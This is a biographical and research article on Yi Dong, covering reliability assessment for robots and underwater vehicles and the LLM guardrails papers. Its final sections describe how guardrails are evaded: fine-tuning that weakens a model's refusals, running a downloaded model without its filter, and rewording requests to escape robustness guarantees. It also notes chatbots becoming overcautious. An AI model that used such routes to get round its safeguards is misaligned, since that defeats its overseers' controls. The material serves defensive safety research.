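# Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool: career and research on trustworthy AI

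## Education, posts and collaborators

Yi Dong is a lecturer in artificial intelligence at the University of Liverpool. Dong studies how to tell whether a machine-learning system is safe and reliable enough to use, and has worked on power grids, robots and, more recently, the models behind chatbots. In AI safety, Dong is known chiefly for *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a position paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. In it, Dong, joint first author Ronghui Mu and seven colleagues argued that developers should build the filters around such models as methodically as engineers build safety-critical software.

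A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to respond to prompts with text. A guardrail is an algorithm that checks an LLM's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to intervene. If a request relates to child exploitation, for example, the guardrail may block it before it reaches the model, or alter the answer to make it harmless. A guardrail works from outside the model, so a company can add one even if it cannot see the model's internals.

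Dong's earlier research dealt more generally with learned components, the parts of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. One example is the part of a driverless car that detects pedestrians in camera images. Engineers subject such parts to verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification meets the real need. A pedestrian detector could pass every test in a specification that covers only daylight and still be unsuitable for a car that drives at night.

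### From Nanjing to Liverpool

Dong trained as an electrical engineer. The first entry in Dong's University of Southampton profile is the Sipailou campus of Southeast University in Nanjing, in 2013–2014, with no degree named. Dong then did a master's degree at Newcastle University in 2015–2016 and a doctorate at the University of Manchester from 2017 to 2021. On an old Liverpool home page, Dong adds that the master's was awarded with distinction and that the PhD was in electrical and electronic engineering, in Manchester's Control System Group, supervised by Zhengtao Ding and Zhirun Hu.

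In 2021 Dong moved to Liverpool as a postdoctoral researcher under Xiaowei Huang, a professor of computer science, and stayed affiliated with Manchester as an academic visitor in its Systems and Software Security group. That post lasted until 2023.

The records after that conflict. Dong's Southampton profile lists a New Frontiers Fellowship in Trustworthy AI there from 2023 to "now". Huang's University of Liverpool page, which has news up to April 2026, still lists Dong as a former postdoc with a permanent job at Southampton. But the University of Liverpool's staff page, *Dr Yi Dong*, lists Dong as a lecturer at Liverpool. Recent work supports the staff page. *Embodied AI in Social Spaces* (Landowska, Gomez Bergin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on care robots that Dong co-wrote, gives only a Liverpool address for Dong, and Huang's laboratory lists Dong as the leader of a project that starts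 in 2027. The entries that place Dong at Southampton are probably out of date. It is hard to say how long Dong spent there, since the 2024 guardrails paper also gives only a Liverpool address.

The University of Liverpool gives no start date for Dong's lectureship. An older version of its page *Dr Yi Dong* shows that Dong was already a lecturer when computer science was part of the School of Electrical Engineering, Electronics and Computer Science. The department is now part of the School of Computer Science and Informatics, and Dong's title has changed from lecturer in computer science to lecturer in artificial intelligence.

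### Huang's laboratory

In 2021, Dong joined the Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems laboratory. In a cyber-physical system, software controls physical equipment, such as a robot or a vehicle. Huang founded the laboratory with the aim that any AI system in a safety-critical setting should come with a certified guarantee, and its members have largely sought a kind of guarantee that is both sound and practical to obtain.

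The group's work began with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a network cannot break a stated rule. In 2017 the group published DLV, one of the first such tools for deep neural networks. DLV searches a network layer by layer for a slightly altered input that changes the network's answer. Exact proof of this kind is NP-hard, so the computation can grow explosively with the size of the network, and Huang accepts that it does not scale to the networks companies use. The group then worked on tighter mathematical bounds on how well a network will perform on data it was not trained on. Those bounds are still loose for large models.

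Huang calls statistical guarantees the "practical sweet spot". A statistical guarantee is a bound on a system's errors that holds with a stated level of confidence. It does not provide certainty, but it can be applied to models of realistic size. As well as producing proofs, the group has adapted testing methods from software engineering, including measures of how much of a network a set of tests has exercised. Huang now wants to extend all of this work to LLMs and to agents, which are programs that use an LLM to choose and take actions.

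The two universities describe Dong's role in the laboratory differently. The Southampton profile says Dong "led" it, while Liverpool's pages name Huang as founder, and Huang claims the title of lead in *Professor Xiaowei Huang*. At least during the postdoctoral years, Dong was formally a research associate under Huang's supervision, according to Dong's own home page from that time. "Led" may refer to running projects within the group. Dong leads four of the 13 projects and programmes in the laboratory's own list, the University of Liverpool's *Projects*, and works on another four under Huang.

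### Who works with Dong on what

Several researchers publish as Yi Dong, so the name alone does not reliably identify the author. The Liverpool researcher's ORCID, a permanent identifier for authors, is 0000-0003-3047-7777. *Yi Dong*, an entry in an online index of computer scientists, links that ORCID to Liverpool and to at least 29 papers from 2021 to 2025. The index lists preprints and their published versions separately, which inflates the count. It also omits the work on electricity from before 2021, which appears in *Research outputs*, the University of Liverpool's list of Dong's publications.

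Dong often publishes with the same people. Huang is a co-author on most of the listed papers since 2021. Ding, Dong's doctoral supervisor, has been a co-author since the first listed paper, a 2019 study of managing demand in a smart grid. Their joint work in 2025 covers the control of groups of robots and teams of LLM agents.

Xingyu Zhao was a postdoc in the laboratory in 2021 and now has a permanent post at the University of Warwick. Zhao's papers with Dong are mostly about reliability, such as how often a robot's learned controller will fail or how to look for hazards in a system with learned parts. Wenjie Ruan of Liverpool is a co-author on the LLM papers, including a broad survey of LLM safety, the guardrails paper, and one on a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Mu, the other first author on the guardrails paper, was a postdoc with Huang in 2023–2024 and is now a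 lecturer at the University of Exeter. Mu also wrote a longer survey of guardrails with Dong.

Jinwei Hu, who began a PhD under Huang in December 2023, is Dong's most frequent recent collaborator after Huang. Hu co-wrote five of Dong's papers from 2025 and 2026 and is first author on four. The fifth paper comes from Southampton, where Shuang Ao and Sarvapali Ramchurn worked with Dong and Hu on keeping an LLM safe when someone adapts it to a new task. Ao and Ramchurn are also on the care-robot project, so Dong has kept working with Southampton researchers since his time there.

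The guardrails paper is largely the laboratory's work. Its nine authors include Huang and six of Huang's current or former students and postdocs. The other two are Ruan and Jie Meng of Loughborough University London. This overlap and the paper's shared first authorship make it difficult to separate Dong's ideas from the group's.

### Grants

The principal investigator is the researcher responsible for a grant. The table separates the projects where Dong has that role, either for the whole project or for Liverpool's part, from those that Huang leads. It is based on the laboratory's list and Dong's own figures, and omits SOLITUDE, an earlier project on underwater vehicles.

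| Project | Funder | Dong's role | Sum | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding LLMs | Alan Turing Institute | Principal investigator | £30,000 | 2023–2024 |
| Creating Safe and Explainable AI | University of Liverpool | Principal investigator | £5,000 | 2024 |
| ICURe | UK Research and Innovation | Principal investigator | £3,700 | 2024 |
| AI-PASSPORT | Innovate UK | Liverpool lead | £1.9m | 2024–2026 or 2024–2027 |
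| Care robots (REACT) | Responsible AI UK | Liverpool lead | £90,000 | 2024–2026 |
| Cultural prompting (CulturAI) | Responsible AI UK | Liverpool lead | £30,000 | 2024–2026 or February 2025–February 2026 |
| Control of hybrid energy storage | Royal Society | Principal investigator | £12,000 | 2025–2027 |
| Attacks on LLM prompts | AIRR | Principal investigator | 20,000 GPU-hours of computing | 2025–2026 |
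| ZOE Lookout | Innovate UK | Principal investigator | £300,000 / £3.7m | April 2027–January 2030 |
| FOCETA | EU Horizon 2020 | Collaborator under Huang | Not stated | 2020–2023 |
| SPACE | UK Privacy Enhancing Technologies Challenge Prize | Co-investigator under Huang | Not stated | 2022–2023 |
| RobustifAI | EU Horizon Europe | Collaborator under Huang | €9.3m | June 2025–May 2028 |

Safeguarding LLMs, one of the small grants, is the closest to the guardrails work. Huang announced it in February 2024 as a literature review, and the survey Dong wrote with Mu has nearly the same title.

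The larger sums fund work on ships. The University of Liverpool's *Maritime security* describes AI-PASSPORT as a British–Korean project on autonomous navigation and more efficient shipping, under a company it calls Selim Limited. The laboratory gives the project's end date as 2026, but Dong gives it as 2027. ZOE Lookout, which has not begun, shares its name with a navigational-safety product from the Edinburgh company Zelim, according to *Zelim*, a page from NATO's programme for defence start-ups, DIANA. The product is one of a family of tools that detect and track small objects on the water. "Selim" may well be a misspelling of Zelim, in which case the two projects have the same industrial partner. The laboratory lists both £300,000 and £3.7 million for ZOE Lookout without explaining the difference; the smaller figure is presumably Liverpool's share of the larger.

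The laboratory's list omits both projects from Responsible AI UK, a national research programme. One of them develops robots for care homes that adapt to the needs and moods of residents and staff. Dong is the only Liverpool member of its 15-person team, and the project's website, REACT, lists Aleksandra Landowska and Ayodeji Abioye as coordinators. Landowska and colleagues observe that most care robots have not found lasting use in care, partly because their designers focused too narrowly on technical performance.

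Dong says they are the Liverpool lead on CulturAI and dates the project to 2024–2026, but Dong is the only source found for Liverpool's involvement. According to the University of Southampton, the project aims to work with the communities concerned to develop a way of writing prompts that makes the output of generative AI more respectful of different cultures. The CulturAI team page lists nine researchers, including the project's leader, Gisela Reyes Cruz of Nottingham, but none from Liverpool. The team's submission to a United Nations inquiry, RAI UK's *RAi Response to Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development Study* (2025), places the team at Nottingham, Southampton and King's College London and gives a 12-month run from February 2025.

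Among the projects under Huang, FOCETA looked for ways to update a system with learned parts without verifying the whole system again. SPACE dealt with training a shared model on data that must stay with its holders. In its design, users agreed on each update among themselves, and the system added random noise before the result reached a central server, to hide each user's contribution.

RobustifAI is by far the largest, with 18 partners in 11 countries, including Siemens and Thales. It combines learned models with explicit logic to make generative AI more robust, and will test the results on driverless cars, robots for patient care and cybersecurity. Liverpool's maritime page calls it Dong's project and attributes the money to a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship. That is almost certainly a mistake, because such fellowships support individual researchers, and a partner, Masaryk University,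 lists the grant under Horizon Europe's programme for digital technology, industry and space, with Huang responsible at Liverpool (*Robustifying Generative AI Through Human-Centric Integration of Neural and Symbolic Methods*). Huang's news page gives the start date as January 2025, but the laboratory's list and Masaryk both give June, and Hebrew University (2025), another partner, specifies 1 June.

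## From power grids to the reliability of learned components

Dong's first papers were about electricity. The 2019 smart-grid study with Ding used distributed optimisation, in which each participant solves its own part of a problem and exchanges results with others, so no central computer needs all the data. Dong then studied battery storage in the electricity market, where battery owners bid a day ahead. *A Strategic Day-ahead Bidding Strategy and Operation for Battery Energy Storage System* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn the highest rewards.

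Both tools also appear in Dong's robotics research, though neither became a way of measuring reliability. A 2023 paper with Ding and Huang, which the University of Liverpool lists among Dong's publications, uses distributed optimisation to control groups of robots. The battery work used reinforcement learning to find the solution, but in the robot papers it produces the controller that somebody has to check. The methods for checking came from software-reliability engineering and formal verification.

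Dong's research shifted from power grids to learned components with SOLITUDE, a project that the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded from 2020 to 2022. The project aimed to produce a safety argument for underwater vehicles with learned components. A safety argument is a structured case that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. The University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE* page lists Dong as the project's postdoc and describes planned demonstrations on two real vehicles, a BlueROV and a Saab Seaeye Falcon.

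### Counting failures cell by cell

A classifier's test score is a poor guide to how often it will fail at sea. The score counts every test image equally, although some scenes occur far more often than others, and it doesn't reflect what happens when an image changes slightly. Dong, Huang and colleagues tried to correct for both problems in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). The final version appeared in a journal in 2023 and is the central paper of Dong's work on robots.

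Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure under the conditions in which people use it. Robustness is how far a model's output stays correct when its input changes slightly. To estimate reliability from robustness, the authors use the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. Software engineers had used such profiles since the 1990s. As far as the authors knew, theirs was the first reliability model for machine learning to combine a profile with evidence of robustness.

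They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and add up:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong, Opᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the failure rate inside that cell. A made-up classifier with three cells shows how the sum works.

| Cell (invented) | Probability in use | Failure rate | Contribution to λ |
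|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

This classifier fails on about 1.3% of inputs. Cell C accounts for 5% of the inputs but about three quarters of the failures, so an engineer with time to fix only one cell should choose C. An unweighted average of the three cells' failure rates would be 7%, more than five times the actual rate.

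Dong and colleagues obtain the real figures in four steps, each of which requires assumptions. First they divide the input space into cells small enough that everything in a cell has the same correct label. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues had observed in 2020 that, in real image collections, items with different labels are separated by a minimum distance. Dong and colleagues assume that such a distance exists for every real classification problem and that they can estimate it from the data they have. They therefore treat any smaller cell as having a single correct label. Their demonstration used points on a square, from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they chose cells 0.004 wide, which gave 62,500 cells.

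The authors then build the profile with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump over every data point and adds the humps together. The result is accurate only if the data represent real use, which they also assume.

To estimate a cell's failure rate, they draw random points from it and count the wrong answers, assuming that inputs are spread evenly within the cell. They check answers against the true label, because a classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust but useless. Where a cell contains labelled data, the label comes from the data. If those labels conflict, the authors conservatively set the failure rate to 1. Many cells contain no data, and there the label comes from a vote among the model's own predictions. The authors must therefore also assume that the model beats random guessing in every cell. Where the model is consistently wrong, the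 vote causes its mistakes to be counted as correct. The authors concede this, and suggest finding a way to detect such regions or paying people to label them.

Finally, they add up the cells' contributions and use the uncertainty of each estimate to calculate an upper bound on λ. They assume that all the estimates are independent, which they admit is hard to justify in practice.

In the demonstration, the model got 1.8% of test points wrong, but its estimated λ was only 0.489%. Weighting all cells equally would have given 0.298%. The profile raised the estimate because the model tends to err near the class boundary, which runs through the busiest part of the square. The published 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899% looks too tight, since the paper's formula gives about 0.88% with the printed variance of 0.000004. The published bound fits only if that variance is actually a standard deviation.

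### What changes with images

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so no computer could check them all. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. They estimate the profile in the compressed space, then test a random sample of cells around images they already have. They also assume that sampling the cells causes most of the uncertainty, so they can neglect errors in the profile and in the cells' failure rates.

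They tried this on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). On each, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which trains the model on images altered to fool it.

| Model | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
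| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The CIFAR-10 rows show the method's value most clearly. The ordinary model makes about half as many test errors as the other model, so test error alone would favour it, but it fails more than three times as often when small changes to the images are taken into account.

### From a number to a safety argument

Dong and colleagues judge a component's failure rate against a tolerable limit, which they derive from the safety of the whole system. Their argument extends the templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues wrote for Dstl in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). The top claim is that the whole system is acceptably safe. Engineers replace this claim with a list of safety requirements, look for ways each part could deviate from its intended behaviour, and draw fault trees to trace how a fault in one part leads to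 an accident. In the underwater case, the vehicle misclassifies an object, the path planner receives a wrong value, and the vehicle comes too close to a pipeline or an oil rig. Engineers then work back down the tree from a tolerable accident rate to find the highest λ that the classifier may have.

The tolerable accident rate is also unsettled. The authors propose using the record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but little such data exists, and they urge the industry to start collecting it. The argument also covers only classification. A vehicle must also locate objects, notice them in time and keep track of them, but the authors left the claims for these functions undeveloped. In slides on the project, Zhao calls the argument complete "vertically", from top claim to evidence, but incomplete "horizontally".

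The paper's underwater trial was entirely simulated. A virtual BlueROV2 followed a route through a tank and had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Adversarial training lowered the detector's average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85 but also lowered its estimated failure rate.

The results were less favourable on a physical robot, a wheeled Jackal that the team trained to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training cut its average precision from 0.99 to 0.80. For one-way signs, it fell to 0.52. Dong and colleagues warn that when accuracy is that low, the extra robustness may not be worthwhile and reliability can get worse.

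They checked the cell method most directly on CORONET, a decision tree that helps hospitals predict how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. The method's estimate matched one from 100,000 random samples. But CORONET has only 11 inputs, so the match is little evidence of how well the method works on images.

### Robots that learn to steer

A classifier gives one answer per image, but a robot's controller makes a long run of decisions, each of which changes what the robot sees next. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) simplified a robot's journey to a chain of risk levels based on its distance from the nearest obstacle: more than three metres, two to three metres, and so on down to a crash. They counted how often the robot moved from each level to each other level in sampled journeys, then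 used a program called a probabilistic model checker to compute the probability of events in the chain.

They defined five properties to compute:

- safety, the probability that a mission ends without a crash
- robustness, the probability that the robot finishes safely after reaching the highest risk level short of a crash
- resilience, which is higher the less the robot strays from a route of negligible risk
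- detection, which is higher the sooner a disturbance brings the robot into a critical situation
- recovery, the time it takes to get back to negligible risk

They left recovery out of the experiments because existing model checkers could not calculate it.

The team worked in a simulated maze and in a laboratory with a Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot. About 300 journeys were enough for stable results. Over 300 rounds of training, resilience and detection stabilised but did not improve, because the reward did not include them. Dong and colleagues then added increasing noise to the robot's sensors. Safety and robustness fell, but resilience rose, partly because its definition excludes journeys that end in a crash, which removes the worst cases from the score.

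The safety measure has a similar flaw. The authors begin by complaining that a vehicle driving in circles is safe but unacceptable, yet their own robot's safety score stayed high early in training, when it crept about without reaching its goal. The chain also records only distance, so a robot heading for a wall and one backing away from it can count as the same state.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reused the sum over cells in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*. Here a cell is a small range of starting positions, the operational profile gives the probability of each start, and a failure is a crash. They replace random sampling within a cell with reachability verification, which computes a region guaranteed to contain every position the vehicle could reach from that cell. If the region never touches an obstacle, every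 path from the cell is safe. If it does, the vehicle might crash but might not, because the region is deliberately larger than the set of positions the vehicle can reach.

The difficulty is that these regions grow at every step. The team started from POLAR, an existing tool that represents a range of values as a polynomial plus a margin of error and passes it through the neural network layer by layer. Most of the network's units output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged, so the team used the slow approximation only for ranges that include both negative and positive values. This cut the average computing time from 128.5 seconds to 6.7 and made the regions tighter. With the original tool, almost every starting point had looked unsafe.

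For this paper the team tested a real BlueROV2 in a water tank, where it had to steer itself into a docking cage. Across 500 starting states, the method estimated lower reliability than random sampling did. Both estimates were low, which Dong and colleagues attribute to a reward that favoured quick docking over safety. To avoid crashing the real vehicle, they ran it only from starting states that the method had certified as safe, and studied the unsafe ones in a virtual copy of the tank. The physical trial therefore supports the method's "safe" verdicts but did not test its "unsafe" ones. Neither this paper nor the one on classifiers reports a trial with the project's other planned vehicle, the Falcon.

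These calculations assume that someone has identified the right hazards. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) examined a hazard-analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. Only two of the 31 studies they surveyed considered both how the learned component was developed and how it behaved in operation. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds the stages of development and the layers inside the network to the analysis. It found hazards in an automatic braking system that an analysis of the finished car would miss, such as a badly designed reward. DeepSTPA also takes more time and money, and the judgment that it is more thorough is based on the authors' own ratings.

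### How far to trust the profile

Nobody has a good operational profile for a machine that has yet to enter service. In these experiments, the profile often reflects how someone assembled the data. CIFAR-10, for example, contains exactly 6,000 pictures of each class because its makers designed it that way. In the docking trial, the profile came from random starting points that the team chose. The team showed that the profile stabilised as they added more starting points, but this doesn't show that real missions would start from the same places.

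The choice of weights changed the ordinary MNIST model's λ by a factor of about 50 or more. With equal weights, λ was higher than the model's test error of 2.35%, and with the estimated profile it was 0.047%. Dong and colleagues reply that engineers can build a profile from the history of similar products, simulation and expert judgement, and that the data need no labels, which keeps the cost down. They call this a manageable engineering problem specific to each application. That is reasonable for self-driving cars, which have millions of miles on record, but much less so for underwater vehicles, where they say there is little information to build a profile from.

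Dong and colleagues only partly solve the problem of high-dimensional inputs. Compression and sampling make the calculation possible, but the sample comes from around images already collected, so the method never tests kinds of scene missing from the data. They acknowledge that this can bias the result and suggest the usual checks on how the sample was drawn. The upper bound does not account for this bias, because it reflects only the number of cells sampled. The calculation is also slow. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the 25,000 cells behind the CIFAR-10 estimate would take about 47 hours to process one at a time. Reachability verification has a harder limit because it needs a full model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and Dong and colleagues say it still does not scale well.

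The profile can also drift over time. If cell C in the invented example became twice as common, at 0.10, and cell A fell to 0.65, the failure rate would rise from 0.0132 to about 0.023, a 75% increase, even though the classifier had not changed. Dong and colleagues propose re-estimating the profile from live data, running a detector for sudden changes alongside it, and updating the safety argument as the figures change. This is sensible, but they did not try it in their case studies. It would also be slowest to detect changes in the rare cells, which can matter most.

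More broadly, the authors defend their method by saying that they know of no equally rigorous one with weaker assumptions. They also built it so that others could replace its parts, including the estimator of failures within a cell. Huang's laboratory has since returned to that part of the problem. The University of Liverpool lists a 2026–2027 project, led by Huang and supported by the UK AI Security Institute, on estimating rare events for AI agents. The entry does not name Dong.

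## The case for engineering guardrails systematically

In May 2023, Huang's laboratory and several partner universities published *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023), a long review of what goes wrong with LLMs and how engineers might check them. Dong was the fifth of 17 authors. The survey examined how far verification and validation methods for image classifiers could be applied to chatbots, and described three obstacles. LLMs are too large to analyse from the inside, so a tester has to work with inputs and outputs alone. The same prompt can produce different answers. Texts are also hard to put in order, and programs that generate test cases rely on an ordering. An engineer can make a picture 1% brighter, but a small edit to a sentence, such as adding "not", can reverse its meaning.

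The survey gave guardrails a single paragraph and called them "a very thin layer of protection". Its chapter on runtime monitors, which check a system as it runs, nevertheless argued for such a layer because proofs require too many resources at this scale and people use models in situations that the training data did not cover. Huang and colleagues doubted that anyone would soon train a model good enough to need no separate monitor.

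The preprint of the guardrails paper followed in February 2024. Seven of its nine authors had also worked on the survey. The conference version appeared in July as *Position* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), with Huang as corresponding author. It acknowledges Alan Turing Institute grant ARC-001, but without enough detail to show whether this is the £30,000 award that Dong held. None of these papers gives Dong's reasons for moving from robots to LLMs, so the route is inferred from the publications. The link in method is explicit, though, because the guardrails paper cites the 2023 reliability work for both its statistical guarantees and its safety arguments.

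### Three tools from 2023

Dong and colleagues examined three guardrail tools that were open source and that they had managed to run themselves.

Llama Guard is itself an LLM, which Meta trained further to classify text. It reads the user's prompt and the chatbot's answer and predicts whether they fall into categories the developer has described, such as violence or fraud. It outputs only this classification, so the surrounding software has to determine how to respond.

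Nvidia NeMo sits between the user and the chatbot. Developers write rules for the conversation in Colang, an Nvidia programming language. NeMo converts a prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the stored example requests with the most similar numbers. If a bank's customer types "Can I get my money back?", the nearest example might be "request a refund". In an ordinary conversation, NeMo then calls an LLM three times: to identify what the user wants, to choose the next step and to write the reply.

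With Guardrails AI, the developer first specifies the structure and type of answer required. The tool wraps around the LLM and checks each answer against this specification, using extra classifiers for problems such as toxicity if necessary. If an answer fails, the tool writes a corrective prompt and checks the LLM's new answer.

The authors compared the tools by their features:

| | Llama Guard | Nvidia NeMo | Guardrails AI |
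|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can define what to detect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can enforce a set response | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks the final output | Yes | No | Yes |
| Handles more than text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neural-symbolic type | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of this comparison is doubtful. The original Llama Guard is built on Llama 2, which handles only text. The authors also write in an appendix that NeMo works only with ChatGPT, although their main text describes it as a toolkit for many LLMs.

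The last row refers to neural-symbolic systems, which combine learned models with explicit rules or logic. In a Type 1 system, a neural network takes in symbols, such as words, and outputs symbols. Llama Guard fits this description well. In a Type 2 system, a rule-based program controls the process and uses learned models for particular tasks, as Guardrails AI does with its classifiers. Dong and colleagues put NeMo in Type 1 because its success depends so heavily on matching the prompt to the right example. But NeMo also runs a program of written rules that calls an LLM, so it could reasonably be classified as Type 2.

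Their main complaint is that all three tools let developers write rules but give them little help in deciding which rules to write or in showing that the result is good enough. NeMo and Guardrails AI apply each rule independently, and it is unclear what happens when two rules conflict. Llama Guard's reliability depends on how well an LLM understands the categories, which nobody can guarantee.

### What a guardrail has to prevent

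The paper sorts the demands on a guardrail into four groups. The first is preventing unintended responses, such as hate speech or help with a crime. Defences that stop known attacks often fail against stronger ones, and Dong and colleagues fear an endless cycle of attack and repair. They would prefer a guarantee that covers every change to a prompt up to a stated size.

Fairness, the second group, needs a different sort of test, which compares the pattern of a chatbot's answers across many questions and groups of people. A single answer that assumes a chief executive is a man proves very little. The paper reports that prompting a model to answer from a particular culture's point of view can reduce cultural bias, but may have no effect or make it worse for some countries. CulturAI, one of the projects Dong lists, also works on such prompts.

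The third group is privacy and copyright. The authors suggest that people put a hidden watermark in texts they consider private or own the rights to, and that developers agree not to train on marked texts. Developers would also have to let owners check whether a text was in the training data and have it removed from the model. The proposal is sensible, but it isn't a guardrail by the paper's own definition, which covers only checks on a model's inputs and outputs. Neither is the paper's advice on fairness, which is to filter training data and adjust the model.

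The last group is hallucination, where a model produces something false or unrelated to the request. Dong and colleagues leave general accuracy to the LLM's developers, which is an awkward line to draw when a hallucination is usually an inaccuracy. They suggest measuring how uncertain the model is about the meaning of its answer. One such measure, semantic entropy, comes from Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues. A tester samples several answers to a question x, groups those that mean the same thing into clusters C, and calculates, as in the preprint *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024):

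H(C|x) = −Σ P(C|x) ln P(C|x)

Here P(C|x) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster C. Suppose nine out of ten answers name Paris, in various wordings, and one names Lyon. The entropy is about 0.33. If the ten answers split evenly among five cities, it rises to 1.61, and a guardrail could withhold the answer or warn the user. But if all ten answers name the same wrong city, the entropy is zero. The 2023 survey had already warned that low uncertainty does not make a prediction reliable.

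### Four proposals

Dong and colleagues first want developers to deal openly with conflicts between requirements. In their clearest example, a general filter may treat words such as "guns" and "crime" as signs of harm, but an LLM for crime prevention is useless if it cannot discuss these topics. A filter designed for the public would therefore fail specialists, and would fail them more often if it got better at detecting the words. They suggest settling such conflicts with methods from requirements engineering that use logic and decision theory, and expect more success in specific applications than in general ones.

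Dong and his co-authors also discuss the conflict between safety and usefulness. Between March and June 2023, ChatGPT's answers to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. When they asked ChatGPT 4 what it would do if it were invisible, it replied that it had no physical form. These examples show caution but don't prove that a guardrail caused it. The paper cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who attributed the changes in GPT-4 more to further training and to the way researchers had tested it.

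The second proposal is that a multidisciplinary team should set and justify the requirements for each application, drawing on developers, users and the people the system affects. A common method blocks any text whose predicted toxicity exceeds a threshold, but Dong and colleagues find no proper justification for the thresholds in use. They take the team approach partly from healthcare, where it has brought local groups together to improve services. They do not explain how the team should resolve disagreements, which is likely to be the hard part.

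Third, they want to couple learning and rules more closely. Learned models would handle common cases, which have plenty of data, and rules would handle rare ones in a way that people can inspect. For the hardest conflicts, they point to Type 6 systems, which carry out symbolic reasoning inside a neural network. This is the least convincing of the four proposals. A rule helps with a rare case only if somebody foresaw it. Moving the reasoning inside a network could also make it harder to inspect, which would lose one of the main benefits of rules.

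The last proposal is to follow a full development cycle, as makers of safety-critical software do. The paper cites ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, and DO-178, one for aircraft software. It recommends the V-model, which pairs every stage of development with its own tests. For the crime-prevention LLM, the team might write a requirement that officers must be able to ask about firearms but must not get instructions for making them. Testers would then check the finished guardrail against that requirement and add their results to the safety argument.

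### How to measure success

Dong and colleagues recommend statistical certification for a single requirement. The 2023 survey gives its general form as a probability greater than 1 − ε that the failure rate is below some limit *l*, where ε is small. For example, if testers send a guardrail 299 randomly chosen harmful requests and it stops every one, they can state with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such requests. A guardrail with a failure rate of 1% or more would stop all 299 less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495).

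The guarantee holds only for requests drawn in the same way as the test set, so the operational profile matters as much for chatbots as it did for underwater vehicles. It is probably harder to estimate for chatbots, because an attacker can deliberately look for requests that the testers left out.

Dong and colleagues also mention randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common result. If the majority is large enough, the method guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the outcome. The guarantee's usefulness for text depends on how one measures the size of a change. If the limit is a number of changed characters, an attacker can far exceed it by rewriting the whole request without changing its meaning.

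For several requirements that conflict, the paper proposes a Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on every measure. Take three invented guardrails:

| Guardrail | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 70% |
| B | 95% | 90% |
| C | 94% | 85% |

B is better than C on both measures, so there is no reason to choose C. A and B are both on the front because each is better than the other on one measure. The calculation rules out bad options like C, but people still have to choose between A and B. A children's homework service might prefer A, and a police force might prefer B.

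The authors want to combine the two methods, with a statistical bound on each measure. The bounds would show, for instance, whether B's one-point lead over C in blocking was more than chance. The combined method requires more testing than certifying each requirement separately, because if four requirements each hold with 95% confidence, the confidence that all four hold may be as low as 80%.

The paper compares kinds of evidence on a scale from 0 to 10 by David Dalrymple and colleagues. It puts ordinary attacks on a model at level 1, some systematic testing at level 5 or 6, and methods with statistical guarantees, including the 2023 reliability work, between 7 and 9. The last rating seems generous for images, where the reliability method relied on samples taken near pictures already in the collection.

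### The 2025 survey

Dong and Mu also led a much longer review, *Safeguarding large language models*, which they posted in June 2024 and published in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in October 2025. It covers six tools instead of three and eight properties instead of four groups. According to its comparison, all six tools address hallucination and toxicity, only NeMo addresses privacy, and none addresses robustness against deliberately altered inputs.

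The survey sorts attacks by how much access the attacker has, which matters because a guardrail on inputs and outputs can't stop someone who downloads the model. They can run it without the guardrail, or train it further until its built-in refusals weaken. Several studies in the survey found that a small amount of extra training was enough to weaken the refusals, and in one of them even training on harmless examples did so. The 2024 preprint also cites tests in which three external guardrails, including NeMo, reduced the average success of attacks only slightly.

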